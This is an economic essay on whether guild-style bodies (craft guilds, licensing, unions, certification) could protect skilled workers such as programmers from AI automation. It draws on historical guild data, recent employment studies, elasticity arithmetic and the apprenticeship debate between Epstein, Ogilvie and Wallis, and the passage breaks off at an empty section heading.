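# Guilds and Professional Bodies as Protection for Skilled Workers Against Automation

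## What guilds control, and what AI is doing to technical work

A guild is an association of people in one line of work who hold a legal right to decide who else may do that work in a given place. Guilds existed in ancient Egypt and Rome, in medieval India and Japan, and in China as late as the nineteenth century. Historians know most about European guilds between about 1000 and 1800, which covered almost all urban crafts and many services, from retailing to chimney-sweeping. Licensed professions such as medicine and law, and unions of skilled workers, have since held some of the same powers.

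In most countries anyone may write software for pay, and no professional body can stop an employer from giving programming work to someone else or to a machine. AI systems now do a good deal of that work. Whether a guild or similar body could protect the people who used to do it depends on what guilds controlled and how AI has so far affected technical jobs.

### The four powers

The general term for this kind of control is guild-style governance, in which an occupation's own members control who enters it, how they work and what they earn. The fullest historical example is the craft guild, an association of master craftsmen with a legal right to control one occupation in one place. *The Economics of Guilds*, a 2014 survey by the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes craft guild activities that amount to four powers.

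Guilds' most basic power was control over who could enter a trade. Some guilds capped their numbers. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal-engravers allowed at most 20 masters and the clockmakers 72. Other guilds had no formal cap but required long training and costly admission. Economists call any such rule, fee, test or quota an entry barrier.

Guilds also regulated methods and quality. Their ordinances prohibited certain techniques, and public authorities punished members who used them. Guilds influenced both prices and pay. A weavers' guild reserved for its members the right to sell cloth made from particular materials, buy the wool and yarn, and hire the spinners, so it could raise selling prices and lower what members paid for materials and labor. Production quotas also helped keep selling prices high.

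Of a guild's powers, control over tools bears most directly on automation. The same weavers' guild could keep looms, fulling-mills and bleaching-fields for its members' use. A guild could also try to have a machine banned, as happened with a ribbon loom that wove with several shuttles at once.

These powers depended on each other, and control of entry was essential to the rest. A guild that set a high price for cloth had to stop outsiders from selling it for less, and a ban on a machine achieved little if a non-member could set one up across the street. The arrangement gave members what economists call a rent, which is income above what open competition would pay, earned because others are kept out.

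### From apprentice to master

In a German town around 1600, the family of a boy who hoped to become a master tailor first had to find a master willing to take him as an apprentice. The master made that choice within the guild's rules, which often favored members' relatives. The family commonly paid the master a premium, and the boy then worked for several years for board and lodging instead of wages. Historians disagree about how much such apprentices learned in that time and whether it took a guild to teach them.

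An apprentice who had served his term became a journeyman, a trained worker who now earned wages from a master but could not open a shop. He had little say in the terms of his employment. In 1781 the pinmakers' guild of a town in Normandy fined a journeyman five years' wages for leaving his job against its rules, and the town authorities backed the guild. In German-speaking lands, journeymen usually spent some years travelling between towns for work before applying to settle.

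The last step, becoming a master, was the most expensive. A journeyman normally needed town citizenship, which he had to inherit or buy. In 1603 Montbéliard charged more than a year of a journeyman's wages for it. He then had to pay the guild's admission fee and satisfy the guild, usually by passing an examination or submitting a masterpiece, a sample of work that the existing masters judged. He also had to pay for entry feasts, gifts and sometimes bribes, which added 25 to 60% to the cost of admission in sixteenth-century Ghent.

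The masters who judged an applicant would later compete with him. Many guilds made admission depend on a vote, a sponsor or a certificate of good reputation, so masters could keep an applicant out simply because they disliked him. In 1553 the journeyman Wolfgang Vincentz extended his travels for a second time because he could not tell which masters in Breslau would oppose him. Once admitted, a master could open a shop, hire journeymen, take apprentices and collect their premiums, and judge later applicants.

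### How large the barriers were

Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, uses a database of 17,384 observations of guilds, covering more than 400 occupations in 23 European societies from the late tenth century to the late nineteenth. In a sample of 1,102 guilds, the average fee for mastership was equal to 276 days of a labourer's wages, more than a labourer earned in a year of full employment.

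In a separate sample of 245 guilds, masters' sons paid fees averaging 43% of what other local applicants paid. At that rate, a son would have owed about 119 days' wages instead of the larger sample's average of 276, though this is only an illustration because the two samples differ. Even with this discount, only 37% of members across 499 guilds were sons of existing members. Guilds admitted outsiders to collect their fees and to replace members lost to high urban mortality.

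Even in towns, masters were a minority. Across 47 towns in nine countries between 1300 and 1800, they made up on average 36% of household heads and 8% of all inhabitants. Their share of household heads varied widely, from between 50 and 80% in London, Augsburg and Danzig to between 10 and 30% in Vienna, Florence and Amsterdam.

Who is in the 36% matters for any comparison with modern workers. A master owned a business. Journeymen and apprentices did much of the labour but did not control the guild, and some of its rules held down their wages or kept them from leaving their jobs. A salaried programmer at a large company is closer in position to a journeyman than to a master.

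### Who enforced the privileges

A guild could expel a member, but it could not by itself stop a non-member from baking bread. For that it needed the town or the state, which granted its charter and punished people who infringed it. Ogilvie's 2014 survey has many examples. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter the equivalent of a maidservant's annual wage for employing a female servant to weave. In 1742 a town court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. Courts punished customers too. In Bohemia in 1662, a count's court fined three villagers for buying cheap garments that guild tailors had not made.

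According to Ogilvie, guild members passed part of their rents to the rulers who granted and enforced their privileges, and neither side could have extracted the money alone. Members had to work to maintain this political bargain. They fought constant disputes with neighbouring trades over which guild owned which task, and lobbied for protection against goods from outside.

Enforcement was patchy, and some historians, including S. R. Epstein, have inferred that the privileges had little economic effect. Ogilvie replies that people paid to obtain, defend and get around the privileges, which they would hardly have done if the privileges had no effect. This seems right, but it establishes only that the privileges had value to somebody, and leaves open whether the guilds did society more good than harm.

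A guild's power to enforce its rules also depended on its jurisdiction, meaning the territory, employers or tasks those rules covered. A craft guild's jurisdiction was often just the town and its immediate surroundings. In England, provincial guilds depended on borough authorities that had no authority beyond the town walls, and trade and industry moved to the countryside. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600.

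Merchant guilds appear in European records from about 1000 and craft guilds from about 1100. By 1500, guilds organised most of the moderately well-paid urban crafts. They then weakened in England and the Low Countries but grew stronger across much of central, northern and southern Europe. France abolished its own guilds in 1791 and also abolished guilds in the lands it occupied. The last European guilds disappeared in 1883.

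### The guild's modern relatives

Several later institutions perform some of the craft guild's functions. Occupational licensing is a law that restricts certain work, called reserved tasks, to people with a licence. Examples include prescribing most medicines and representing a client in many courts. Certification gives people who pass a test a title that signals skill, but people without the title may still do the work. A craft union represents employees who share one skilled occupation, such as printers or electricians, and bargains with their employers. A voluntary association has members and perhaps a code of conduct, but no legal power over non-members.

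The table sets them against the four powers. It describes the typical case, and individual bodies vary a good deal between countries.

| Body | Entry | Methods and quality | Prices and pay | Tools | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft guild | Yes: training, examination, fee, sometimes a cap on numbers | Yes, by ordinance | Yes, in large part: selling prices, input costs, journeymen's terms | Yes: could reserve equipment or seek a ban on a machine | Town and state authorities, courts |
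| Licensed profession | Yes, by law | Yes: standards of practice and discipline | Seldom directly, though fewer entrants can mean higher fees | Indirectly, through standards of practice | State licensing board, courts |
| Certifying body | To the title only | Over title-holders only | No | No | The body, which can withdraw the title; employers and customers who ask for it |
| Craft union | Sometimes, through apprenticeships or hiring halls | Partly, through agreed work rules | Yes, by bargaining | Sometimes, by a clause in the contract | Members, by striking; arbitrators and courts, under the contract |
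| Voluntary association | To membership only | Advice and a code of conduct | No | No | The association, by expulsion |

Of the powers guilds held, control over tools has declined fastest in modern bodies. A licensing law usually determines who may do a task and lets that person choose the tools. A union can win a say over machinery, but it has to bargain for it with each employer or industry, and the clause lapses with the contract. None of the modern bodies routinely asks the state to outlaw a labour-saving technology.

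Programmers have many certificates and associations, but both are in the weakest rows of the table, where a firm faces no penalty for ignoring the professional body.

### What AI agents do in programming

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors, without a person directing each step. One well-documented project shows how far agents had come by the middle of 2026. Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate all of it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing Bun to crash.

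The original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. Claude then translated three files as a trial, followed by the other 1,400 or so. For each task, one instance of Claude wrote the code and at least two others checked it for faults without having seen the first one's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once and produced around 1,300 lines a minute. In further rounds, Claude fixed compiler errors and then failing tests, until Bun's entire existing test suite passed on all six platforms Bun supports.

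This took 11 days from start to merge, in May 2026. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

Sumner has a stake in the project. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the model was one Anthropic had not yet released. But Sumner says Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found convincing signs of that version in an ordinary installation of the tool (Willison, 2026).

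The job also suited the method unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and more than a million automatic checks could test whether it did. Most programming starts from a vaguer request. The port also did not put three engineers out of work for a year. Sumner says that without AI the team would never have attempted it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

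The human still had to design the process, read its output, repair it when it went wrong and decide when to merge. No rule required that person to hold a qualification. Bun's owner could have given the supervision to anyone, or done without it.

### What has happened to jobs

AI can be capable of doing a task without eliminating the job, and the evidence on employment is much less dramatic than the evidence on technical ability. The most detailed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, for firms that could be followed every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The study ranks occupations by how far language models could perform or speed up their tasks, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group by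 age.

They see no general loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and it rose about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

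Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline. The pattern also holds when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so a slump in software does not fully explain it. The 19% figure is for exposed occupations in general and does not measure the loss among young programmers.

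Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, which responds to the 2025 version of the study, instead attributes the pattern to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. That explanation now looks weaker, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate.

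Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. Before any adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to about 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper notes that AI may affect employment through education, since models are strongest at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. That could be so, but the data cannot distinguish this from a separate decline in jobs for young graduates. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the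 payroll sample, and some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT.

In France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations that generative AI can most easily perform or assist, according to *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026). The study also finds that terminations have fallen, and that firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Press accounts put the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*) and at a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations (Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail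 sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026)). The latter article adds that the more a job lends itself to remote work, the easier it is to automate, which would put many programming jobs at risk.

In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), another study for the agency, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. But the figures for coding are close to the American pattern. According to a summary on redim.ca, jobs in coding-intensive professions increased overall, but the gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, and employment of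 coders under 30 stagnated.

Where these studies find a difference between exposed and other jobs, it is mostly in hiring. In the American payroll data, separations (resignations and layoffs combined) became less common among young workers after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The Bank of Canada likewise attributes the higher unemployment risk in exposed occupations since 2019 mainly to difficulty finding a job, and finds little difference in how often people lose or leave one. This matters for any proposal modelled on guilds, because guilds relied mainly on entry barriers, which favour people already in a trade, and those people have so far lost least.

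DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the period is short and firms' adoption of AI is still modest. AI can replace workers, but it can also raise their productivity enough to increase demand for them. The data also lag behind the technology. The American payroll series ends in June 2026, about six weeks after Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun, and other firms could not yet buy the model that wrote much of that version.

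## The case for restricting a trade to protect its workers

AI has so far hurt young applicants more than experienced workers, but the case for restricting a trade rests on the risk of large job losses, even if they have not happened yet. If an employer tries out a machine that does most of a court interpreter's job, an interpreter who trained for six years cannot sell that training and can use only part of the skill in another occupation. Insurance is unlikely to help. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn in the same year, but a machine that can replace one interpreter can replace nearly all of them, so the claims would arrive together.

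The interpreter is also weak when bargaining alone, because anyone who refuses a lower fee can expect a colleague to accept it. AI tools can weaken the interpreter's position further, even where they help with the work. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, point out that a tool can make a worker more productive but less scarce, because it lets many others produce similar work. In their view, scarcity sustains high pay and occupational status.

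A body that controls entry and reserves tasks for its members can restore some of that scarcity. On this view, the rent members earn substitutes for the missing insurance. Customers pay somewhat more, and members whose skill is losing value keep their income or lose it slowly enough to retire or retrain.

### From Becher to social closure

Johann Joachim Becher, a seventeenth-century Austrian imperial councillor, defended guilds by arguing that "competition weakens the livelihood of the community". Ogilvie quotes Becher and a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who imagined a shoemaker arriving with new tools and making 70 shoes a day where others made 20. The writer warned that this would be "the ruin of 100 or 200 shoemakers".

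The warning makes sense only if the tools spread. Suppose 200 shoemakers each sell 20 shoes a day, and customers want no more than those 4,000. One shoemaker with the new tools makes 70 a day, enough to replace two or three colleagues. But if the tools spread, 58 shoemakers could supply the whole market, and the other 142 would have no work.

The assumption that customers want a fixed number of shoes is doubtful, although according to Ogilvie many guild members thought there was only so much work to go around. Cheaper shoes may sell in larger numbers, and if sales grow enough, the trade can even expand. The Catalan writer's fear is reasonable for goods whose sales rise little when the price falls, but mistaken for many others.

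Ogilvie also observes that long compulsory training in one technique gave masters a motive to resist any change that devalued it. She counts this as a harm because it held back innovation. Defenders of restriction can argue from the same fact that the masters' investment in their skills was worth protecting.

Sociologists call this practice social closure, in which a group raises its own rewards by keeping other people out of the positions it holds. Kim Weeden applied the idea to American occupations in a 2002 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, "Why do some occupations pay more than others?" The methods Weeden describes include licensing, educational credentials, voluntary certification, professional associations and unions. These can raise pay by restricting the supply of workers, but also by increasing demand for members' services, for example by steering customers towards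 approved practitioners or signalling quality.

LSE's *College majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) summarises research linking licensing, credentials and collective bargaining to higher pay than workers' skills would explain. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, found that closure raised average occupational wages in both countries, despite their very different labour markets. Comparisons between occupations have a weakness, though, because well-paid occupations may find it easier to organise barriers. Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, also found no wage gain from licensing.

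### When a shortage of workers raises their pay

How much a shortage raises pay depends on the buyers. Builders hire plasterers because people want houses, so economists call the demand for plasterers a derived demand. The economist Alfred Marshall used this example in *Principles of Economics* (1890) to set out four conditions under which a cut in the supply of plasterers' labour would sharply raise its price.

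Builders must have no good substitute for plasterers at a moderate price. Customers must be willing to pay much more for a house rather than go without one. Plasterers' wages must also be a small part of the cost of a house. If wages make up 2% of that cost, a 50% rise in them adds only 1% to it and puts off few buyers.

Marshall's last condition is that others on the building site accept lower earnings when a shortage of plasterers holds up construction. Bricklayers and employers may do so if they cannot easily find other work, and this leaves more money for the plasterers. Part of a restricted trade's gain can therefore come from the pay of the workers alongside it.

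Marshall also noted that builders could limit the gain by leaving out the plaster, using less of it, or having people outside the trade do the work tolerably well.

Economists combine most of this in one number, the elasticity of demand for labour, which is the percentage by which employers reduce the number of workers they want when pay rises by 1%. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the formula:

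elasticity = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the trade's share of total cost. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace the trade's workers with other inputs, and η is the elasticity of demand for the finished product. The formula holds the prices of other inputs fixed, so it leaves out the squeeze on the bricklayers.

Economists associate John Hicks with a correction to Marshall's rule that a trade is better protected when its wages are a small share of total cost. *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs* (2025) explains that the rule holds only when σ, which measures how easily employers can replace the workers, is smaller than η, which measures how easily customers can give up the product. When σ is larger, a small share leaves the trade more exposed.

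### What a machine does to the arithmetic

Imagine a trade of 1,000 people who each earn $50,000, or $50 million in all. Their pay is a tenth of the cost of the product, and σ and η are both 0.5. The elasticity of demand for their labour is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 0.5. If the trade cuts its numbers by 10%, pay rises until employers want only the remaining 900 people. Dividing 10% by 0.5 gives a rise of about 20%.

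Then a manufacturer brings out a machine that does much of the same work, and σ rises to 3.3. The elasticity becomes 0.9 × 3.3 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 3, so the same 10% cut raises pay by only about 3%. The table also includes an elasticity of 1, which is roughly what empirical studies find for most types of labour, according to *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs*.

| Elasticity of demand for the trade's labour | Rise in pay after a 10% cut in numbers | Pay per member | Total earnings of the 900 (before the cut: $50 million) |
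|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no machine) | 20% | $60,000 | $54.0 million |
| 1 (typical estimate) | 10% | $55,000 | $49.5 million |
| 3 (machine available) | 3.3% | about $51,700 | $46.5 million |

Dividing one percentage by the other is exact only for very small changes. If elasticity were constant along the demand curve, the rises would be about 23% in the first case and 3.6% in the last, and the conclusion would not change.

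Before the machine, the 900 who remain gain $9 million in total, while the 100 who have to leave lose $5 million if they find no other work. The 900 could therefore compensate them in full and still gain, at the expense of customers and neighbouring trades. With the machine available, the 900 gain only about $1.5 million, which is too little for full compensation. The trade's small share of total cost has also become a disadvantage. With σ at 3.3, the trade faces an elasticity of 3, but it would face only 1.9 if it made up half the cost.

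Besides making employers more sensitive to pay, a machine that gets cheaper reduces the number of people they want at any given rate of pay. Suppose that at $50,000 employers now want only 700 people, and the elasticity is still 3. Pay would settle at about $44,400 with all 1,000 members competing for work, or about $46,000 if the trade capped its numbers at 900. The cap does slow the fall, as its defenders say, but only by about $1,600 per member. To keep pay at $50,000, the trade would have to shrink to 700, and shrink again each time the machine improved.

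Limiting the number of people in a trade protects them little unless something also limits the use of the machine. Where a law or a contract reserves the task for members, employers can't use the machine instead, and σ falls back towards 0.5. Demand for members then returns to roughly its old level, so the trade may not even need to cut its numbers. Even this protection may not last. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that when credentials hold a price up while the cost of producing the work collapses, the resulting rents are politically unstable.

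### Certifying that a person did the work

A trade can also make machines a weaker substitute for its workers by giving buyers a reason to prefer a person. McGurk and Khachaturov apply this idea in a proposal published in May 2026. They want certificates to show "constitutive human presence", meaning that a particular person's judgment, attention, accountability or personal involvement is part of what the buyer pays for.

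Such a certificate would record who made the final judgment, who was liable, who dealt with the client in person and which stages a machine carried out. It would not require the work to be free of AI, since McGurk and Khachaturov expect most work to combine human and AI contributions. They also reject relying on software to detect AI output, because its reliability is disputed.

They expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know and later, as imitations improve, on certification bodies, labelling standards and trusted brokers. They want workers to be able to move their certificates between platforms or professional institutions and to share in governing the scheme, because otherwise the platforms that run it could keep the extra money. They rule out continuous monitoring of how people work.

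The scheme would raise demand for human work because some buyers will pay more for it than for a comparable machine product. They may want a relationship, as with a therapist or tutor. They may value an object's origin, as with handmade ceramics. Or they may need someone who is accountable for mistakes, as with a lawyer or licensed engineer.

A label for human work is reliable only if a false claim costs machine producers more than the premium customers pay, while proving a true one costs human producers less. Suppose customers pay $40 extra for a certified report. If proof of human work costs $5 and a false claim costs $100 in expected penalties and lost reputation, human producers will certify and machine producers will not. If better imitation lets most fakes escape detection, the expected cost of a false claim might fall to $30, and the label would soon be worthless. McGurk and Khachaturov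 expect the premium to grow as machine output spreads, which would also make cheating more tempting.

Experiments provide evidence of the premium, mostly for creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings less, and rated their worth lower, when they were labeled as machine-made. This was true even of participants who said they could not tell human work from machine work. According to the paper's subtitle, people who love AI-generated art think a human made it. If so, human artists gain little from the preference for human work unless someone certifies that they made it.

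How many people the premium could support is much less clear. McGurk and Khachaturov describe its effect on workers' bargaining power as under-tested, and they acknowledge that industrialisation did not generally make artisans more valuable, because factories undersold them. The market for certified human work may be "deep in value but shallow in employment capacity", with demand coming mainly from wealthy buyers and from institutions that need an accountable person. They expect AI to put the most pressure on standardised work that is easy to check and whose origin does not matter to the buyer. Claude's translation of Bun was close to this kind of work.

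### Income support instead of restriction

If the aim is to protect people's incomes, a government could do so directly, without keeping anyone out of a trade or stopping employers from using machines. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. A universal basic income pays everyone, whether they work or not.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) argues that AI raises total output, so some redistribution can leave every kind of worker better off. In its model, the government taxes workers whose skills AI complements and subsidises those whom AI can replace, to hold the ratio between their incomes at a chosen level. As AI improves, the gap in wages before tax widens, so the tax rate has to keep rising.

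In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider a future in which AI performs every economically valuable task better than people. Wages would then make up a shrinking share of income, so policies that protect wages would protect less and less of it. Most income would go to the few people who own capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public shares above 0.9. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone a stake in capital, or paying a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

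Wage insurance may also reduce the pressure to automate. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates saves on wages, but other firms bear much of the loss when its former workers spend less. Firms as a group therefore automate too much. This excess shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their lost income through new jobs or wage insurance. A basic income raises living standards in the model but does not change the incentive to over-automate.

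Defenders of restriction can reply that work brings status and bargaining power as well as income. *What is Work For?* (2026) argues that payments cannot make up for the loss of an occupation that workers value for its standing, its community or the work itself. This argument applies only to some workers, since a large enough payment would compensate people who work mainly for the money.

The evidence on well-being partly supports this reply. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research, reports that basic income does not replace the "latent" (non-financial) benefits of work. It also reports that unemployed people become significantly happier when they pass retirement age and no longer count as unemployed, even if their income and routine stay the same. This suggests that status matters apart from money, but also that people can regain it without a job. The review finds that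 the effect of being out of work depends heavily on whether people chose it, and that good unemployment benefits considerably reduce the harm. Entry barriers protect members' choices but remove an option for the people they exclude.

The reply is stronger on bargaining power. A basic income helps, since someone who can live without a job can turn down a bad offer, and *Beyond Automation* (2025) lists protection against lost bargaining power among the policy's advantages. But the payment does not correct managers' excessive reliance on AI output or workers' uneven access to the tools. It also gives recipients no say in whether an employer adopts a machine or who checks what the machine produces. Members of an occupation that controls a reserved task have that say as long as the state or the employer upholds the reservation.

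Wage insurance would do little for young applicants, because it replaces part of an earlier wage, which many of them never had. A basic income would reach them but would not give them the experience that comes with a first job.

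## The case for guilds as keepers of skill and training

A first job teaches skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, and someone has to pay for the teaching. The economic historian S. R. Epstein based his defence of guilds on this problem. In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), he argues that craft guilds existed mainly to make training possible. He accepts that they took monopoly profits when they could, but denies that they arose or survived for that reason.

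Epstein was answering Adam Smith, who thought England's seven-year apprenticeships lasted far longer than most crafts required and served only to keep competitors out. Epstein thought Smith wrongly assumed that a master could pass on his skill at almost no cost. Much of that skill was tacit knowledge, which people can demonstrate but cannot fully put into words. *Economics of apprenticeship* gives the examples of barbers, coopers and cabinetmakers, who could learn their trades only by watching and copying someone who already practised them.

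### Why both sides wanted a guarantee

Teaching an apprentice took up a master's time and spoiled some of his materials, and the master also had to house and feed him. The master recovered these costs later, once the apprentice could do useful work for less than the market wage. But craft skills were useful to other employers too, so a half-trained apprentice could leave for a rival master, who had no training costs to recover and could offer higher pay. Because of this "poaching problem", a master who expected to lose his apprentices had little reason to train them well, or at all.

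The apprentice also took a risk, because a master could use him as cheap labour, teach him little and dismiss him early. Only a few local employers could use what he was learning, so bad training could do him lasting harm.

According to Epstein, guilds reduced both risks. Every master had to belong, so a guild could fine, expel or boycott those who broke the apprenticeship rules. Masters gave apprentices reasons to stay by charging an entry fee, raising their wages over the term and promising a payment at the end. Guilds made rules against inadequate training, and found an apprentice a new master if the first one died. They could not supervise the teaching itself, so they set a minimum length for apprenticeships. From the late Middle Ages, certificates of apprenticeship helped journeymen prove their training to masters in other towns.

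Epstein explains the discount for masters' sons in the same way. He sees the admission fee as a deposit against bad behaviour, which a guild could safely reduce for families it already knew.

To show that training came first, he points out that the earliest records of craft guilds concern apprenticeship contracts. He adds that in late eighteenth-century England, more apprentices left before finishing as the guilds lost influence. This correlation fits his theory but supports it only weakly, because industry was also changing rapidly at the time.

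### A four-year apprenticeship in figures

A master who trains an apprentice for four years might spend 20 a year on teaching and 5 a year on wages. The apprentice's work is worth 10 in the first year, then 20, 30 and 40. Over the four years the master spends 100 and receives 100, so he breaks even only at the end. If the apprentice leaves after the third year, the master has spent 75 and received 60, a loss of 15. A rival could pay the apprentice 30 for the fourth year and still gain 10. A guild that prevents rivals from hiring apprentices early makes the master willing to take one.

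If AI halves the value of the apprentice's work, the master still spends 100 but receives only 50, so he loses 50 even if the apprentice stays to the end. Penalties for leaving don't help, because the apprentice costs more than he produces in each of the four years.

AI could also make a beginner's work less valuable and an advanced trainee's more valuable, as in the last column of the table.

| | No AI | AI halves the value of all the apprentice's work | AI lowers the value of early work and raises that of late work |
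|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work in years 1 to 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 5, 10, 30, 55 |
| Master's balance if the apprentice leaves after year 3 | −15 | −45 | −30 |
| Master's balance after year 4 | 0 | −50 | 0 |

In that case the master breaks even again if the apprentice stays, but he loses twice as much as before if the apprentice leaves after year three. A guarantee against poaching is therefore worth more than it was without AI. Guild rules can protect an apprenticeship only if the master at least breaks even when the apprentice stays.

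### Training with and without guilds

Ogilvie doubts that guilds provided the training their rules required. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' children who had served none, and a quarter entered through "privileges", which guilds sold. In the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild, fewer than one new master in ten had served a guild apprenticeship. More than half were masters' sons who had not served one, and a third held privileges.

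According to Epstein's article, a master's son needed no formal contract because his father's authority took its place. A goldsmith's son may therefore have learned the craft at home. This could account for many of the seemingly untrained sons in both cities, but not for the people who bought their way in.

Ogilvie also compares countries. Linen weaving, ribbon making and scythe making had guilds in many regions of Germany, Austria, Italy and Spain but not in many parts of England, the Low Countries and Switzerland, yet people learned these crafts in both groups. In many crafts, masters and families made private agreements, which were enforceable like any other contract. Customers willingly hired women and Jews whom the guilds had refused to train, and Ogilvie describes their skills as indistinguishable from those of guild members. She concludes that guilds were neither necessary nor sufficient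 for training.

The historian Patrick Wallis questions whether apprentices stayed as long as Epstein's theory requires. His *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (2008) shows that a high proportion of apprenticeships in seventeenth-century London ended early. *Rules and reality* (Minns and Wallis 2012) finds that many apprentices in London and Bristol arrived late or left early, while others seem to have gone away and returned shortly before their terms ended. *Failure or Flexibility?* examines more than 7,000 contracts from several cities in three countries and finds that a substantial minority of apprentices did not finish.

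If Epstein is right, so many departures should have discouraged masters from training apprentices. Wallis argues that the two sides spread costs and repayments over the contract so that neither lost much if it ended early. An upfront premium is one way to do this. In the invented apprenticeship without AI, the master is furthest behind after year two, when he is down 20. If the apprentice's family pays him 20 at the start, he avoids a loss no matter when the apprentice leaves.

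The family then needs protection against paying the premium and getting little for it. According to Wallis's *Labour, law and training in early modern London*, the city's court provided this protection. It released apprentices from their contracts almost automatically and let them recover part of the premium, depending on who was at fault and how much of the term they had served. Between 3 and 8% of apprentices obtained a discharge this way. London also had guilds, so its experience does not prove that training would have gone as well without them, but it does show that long training contracts could survive weak enforcement.

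### How Epstein and Prak answer

Epstein accepts that practice was flexible. He describes the official length of an apprenticeship as a negotiable benchmark and notes that able apprentices could become journeymen before their contracts expired. He also stresses that many craftsmen avoided the guilds. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to one.

Epstein cites evasion of guild rules as evidence against the guilds' monopoly power, but it also weakens his own theory. A master outside the guild had much less to fear from its penalties if he took someone else's apprentice, so guilds that were too weak to keep out competitors probably couldn't stop much poaching either.

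Epstein replies that crafts without guilds still had informal apprenticeship rules. In Milan and Douai, where the authorities banned craft organisations, fraternities took on a similar role. He admits that historians had not yet systematically studied what replaced guilds in such places. His reply supports his view that training needs rules, but it also suggests that those rules did not always need a legal monopoly.

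Maarten Prak, a Dutch historian who also defends guilds, puts less weight on penalties. He has argued that the painters' guilds of St Luke helped the seventeenth-century Dutch art market succeed by serving as a structure and a network. Prak and Wallis (2019), in the *Introduction* to a book on European apprenticeship, also cite research that treats apprenticeship as a way of preparing unruly young people for adulthood. If it served that purpose too, a term longer than the craft required may have had a reason other than keeping out competitors. Epstein reports that apprentices who started older served shorter terms, which fits this reading.

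*Failure or Flexibility?* argues that cities and guilds sustained the market for training by letting apprentices leave early, which made a long contract less risky to sign. This defence of guilds is more convincing than Epstein's because it fits the evidence on departures, but it reverses his mechanism by giving guilds some credit for being lenient.

### Keeping an apprentice by teaching slowly

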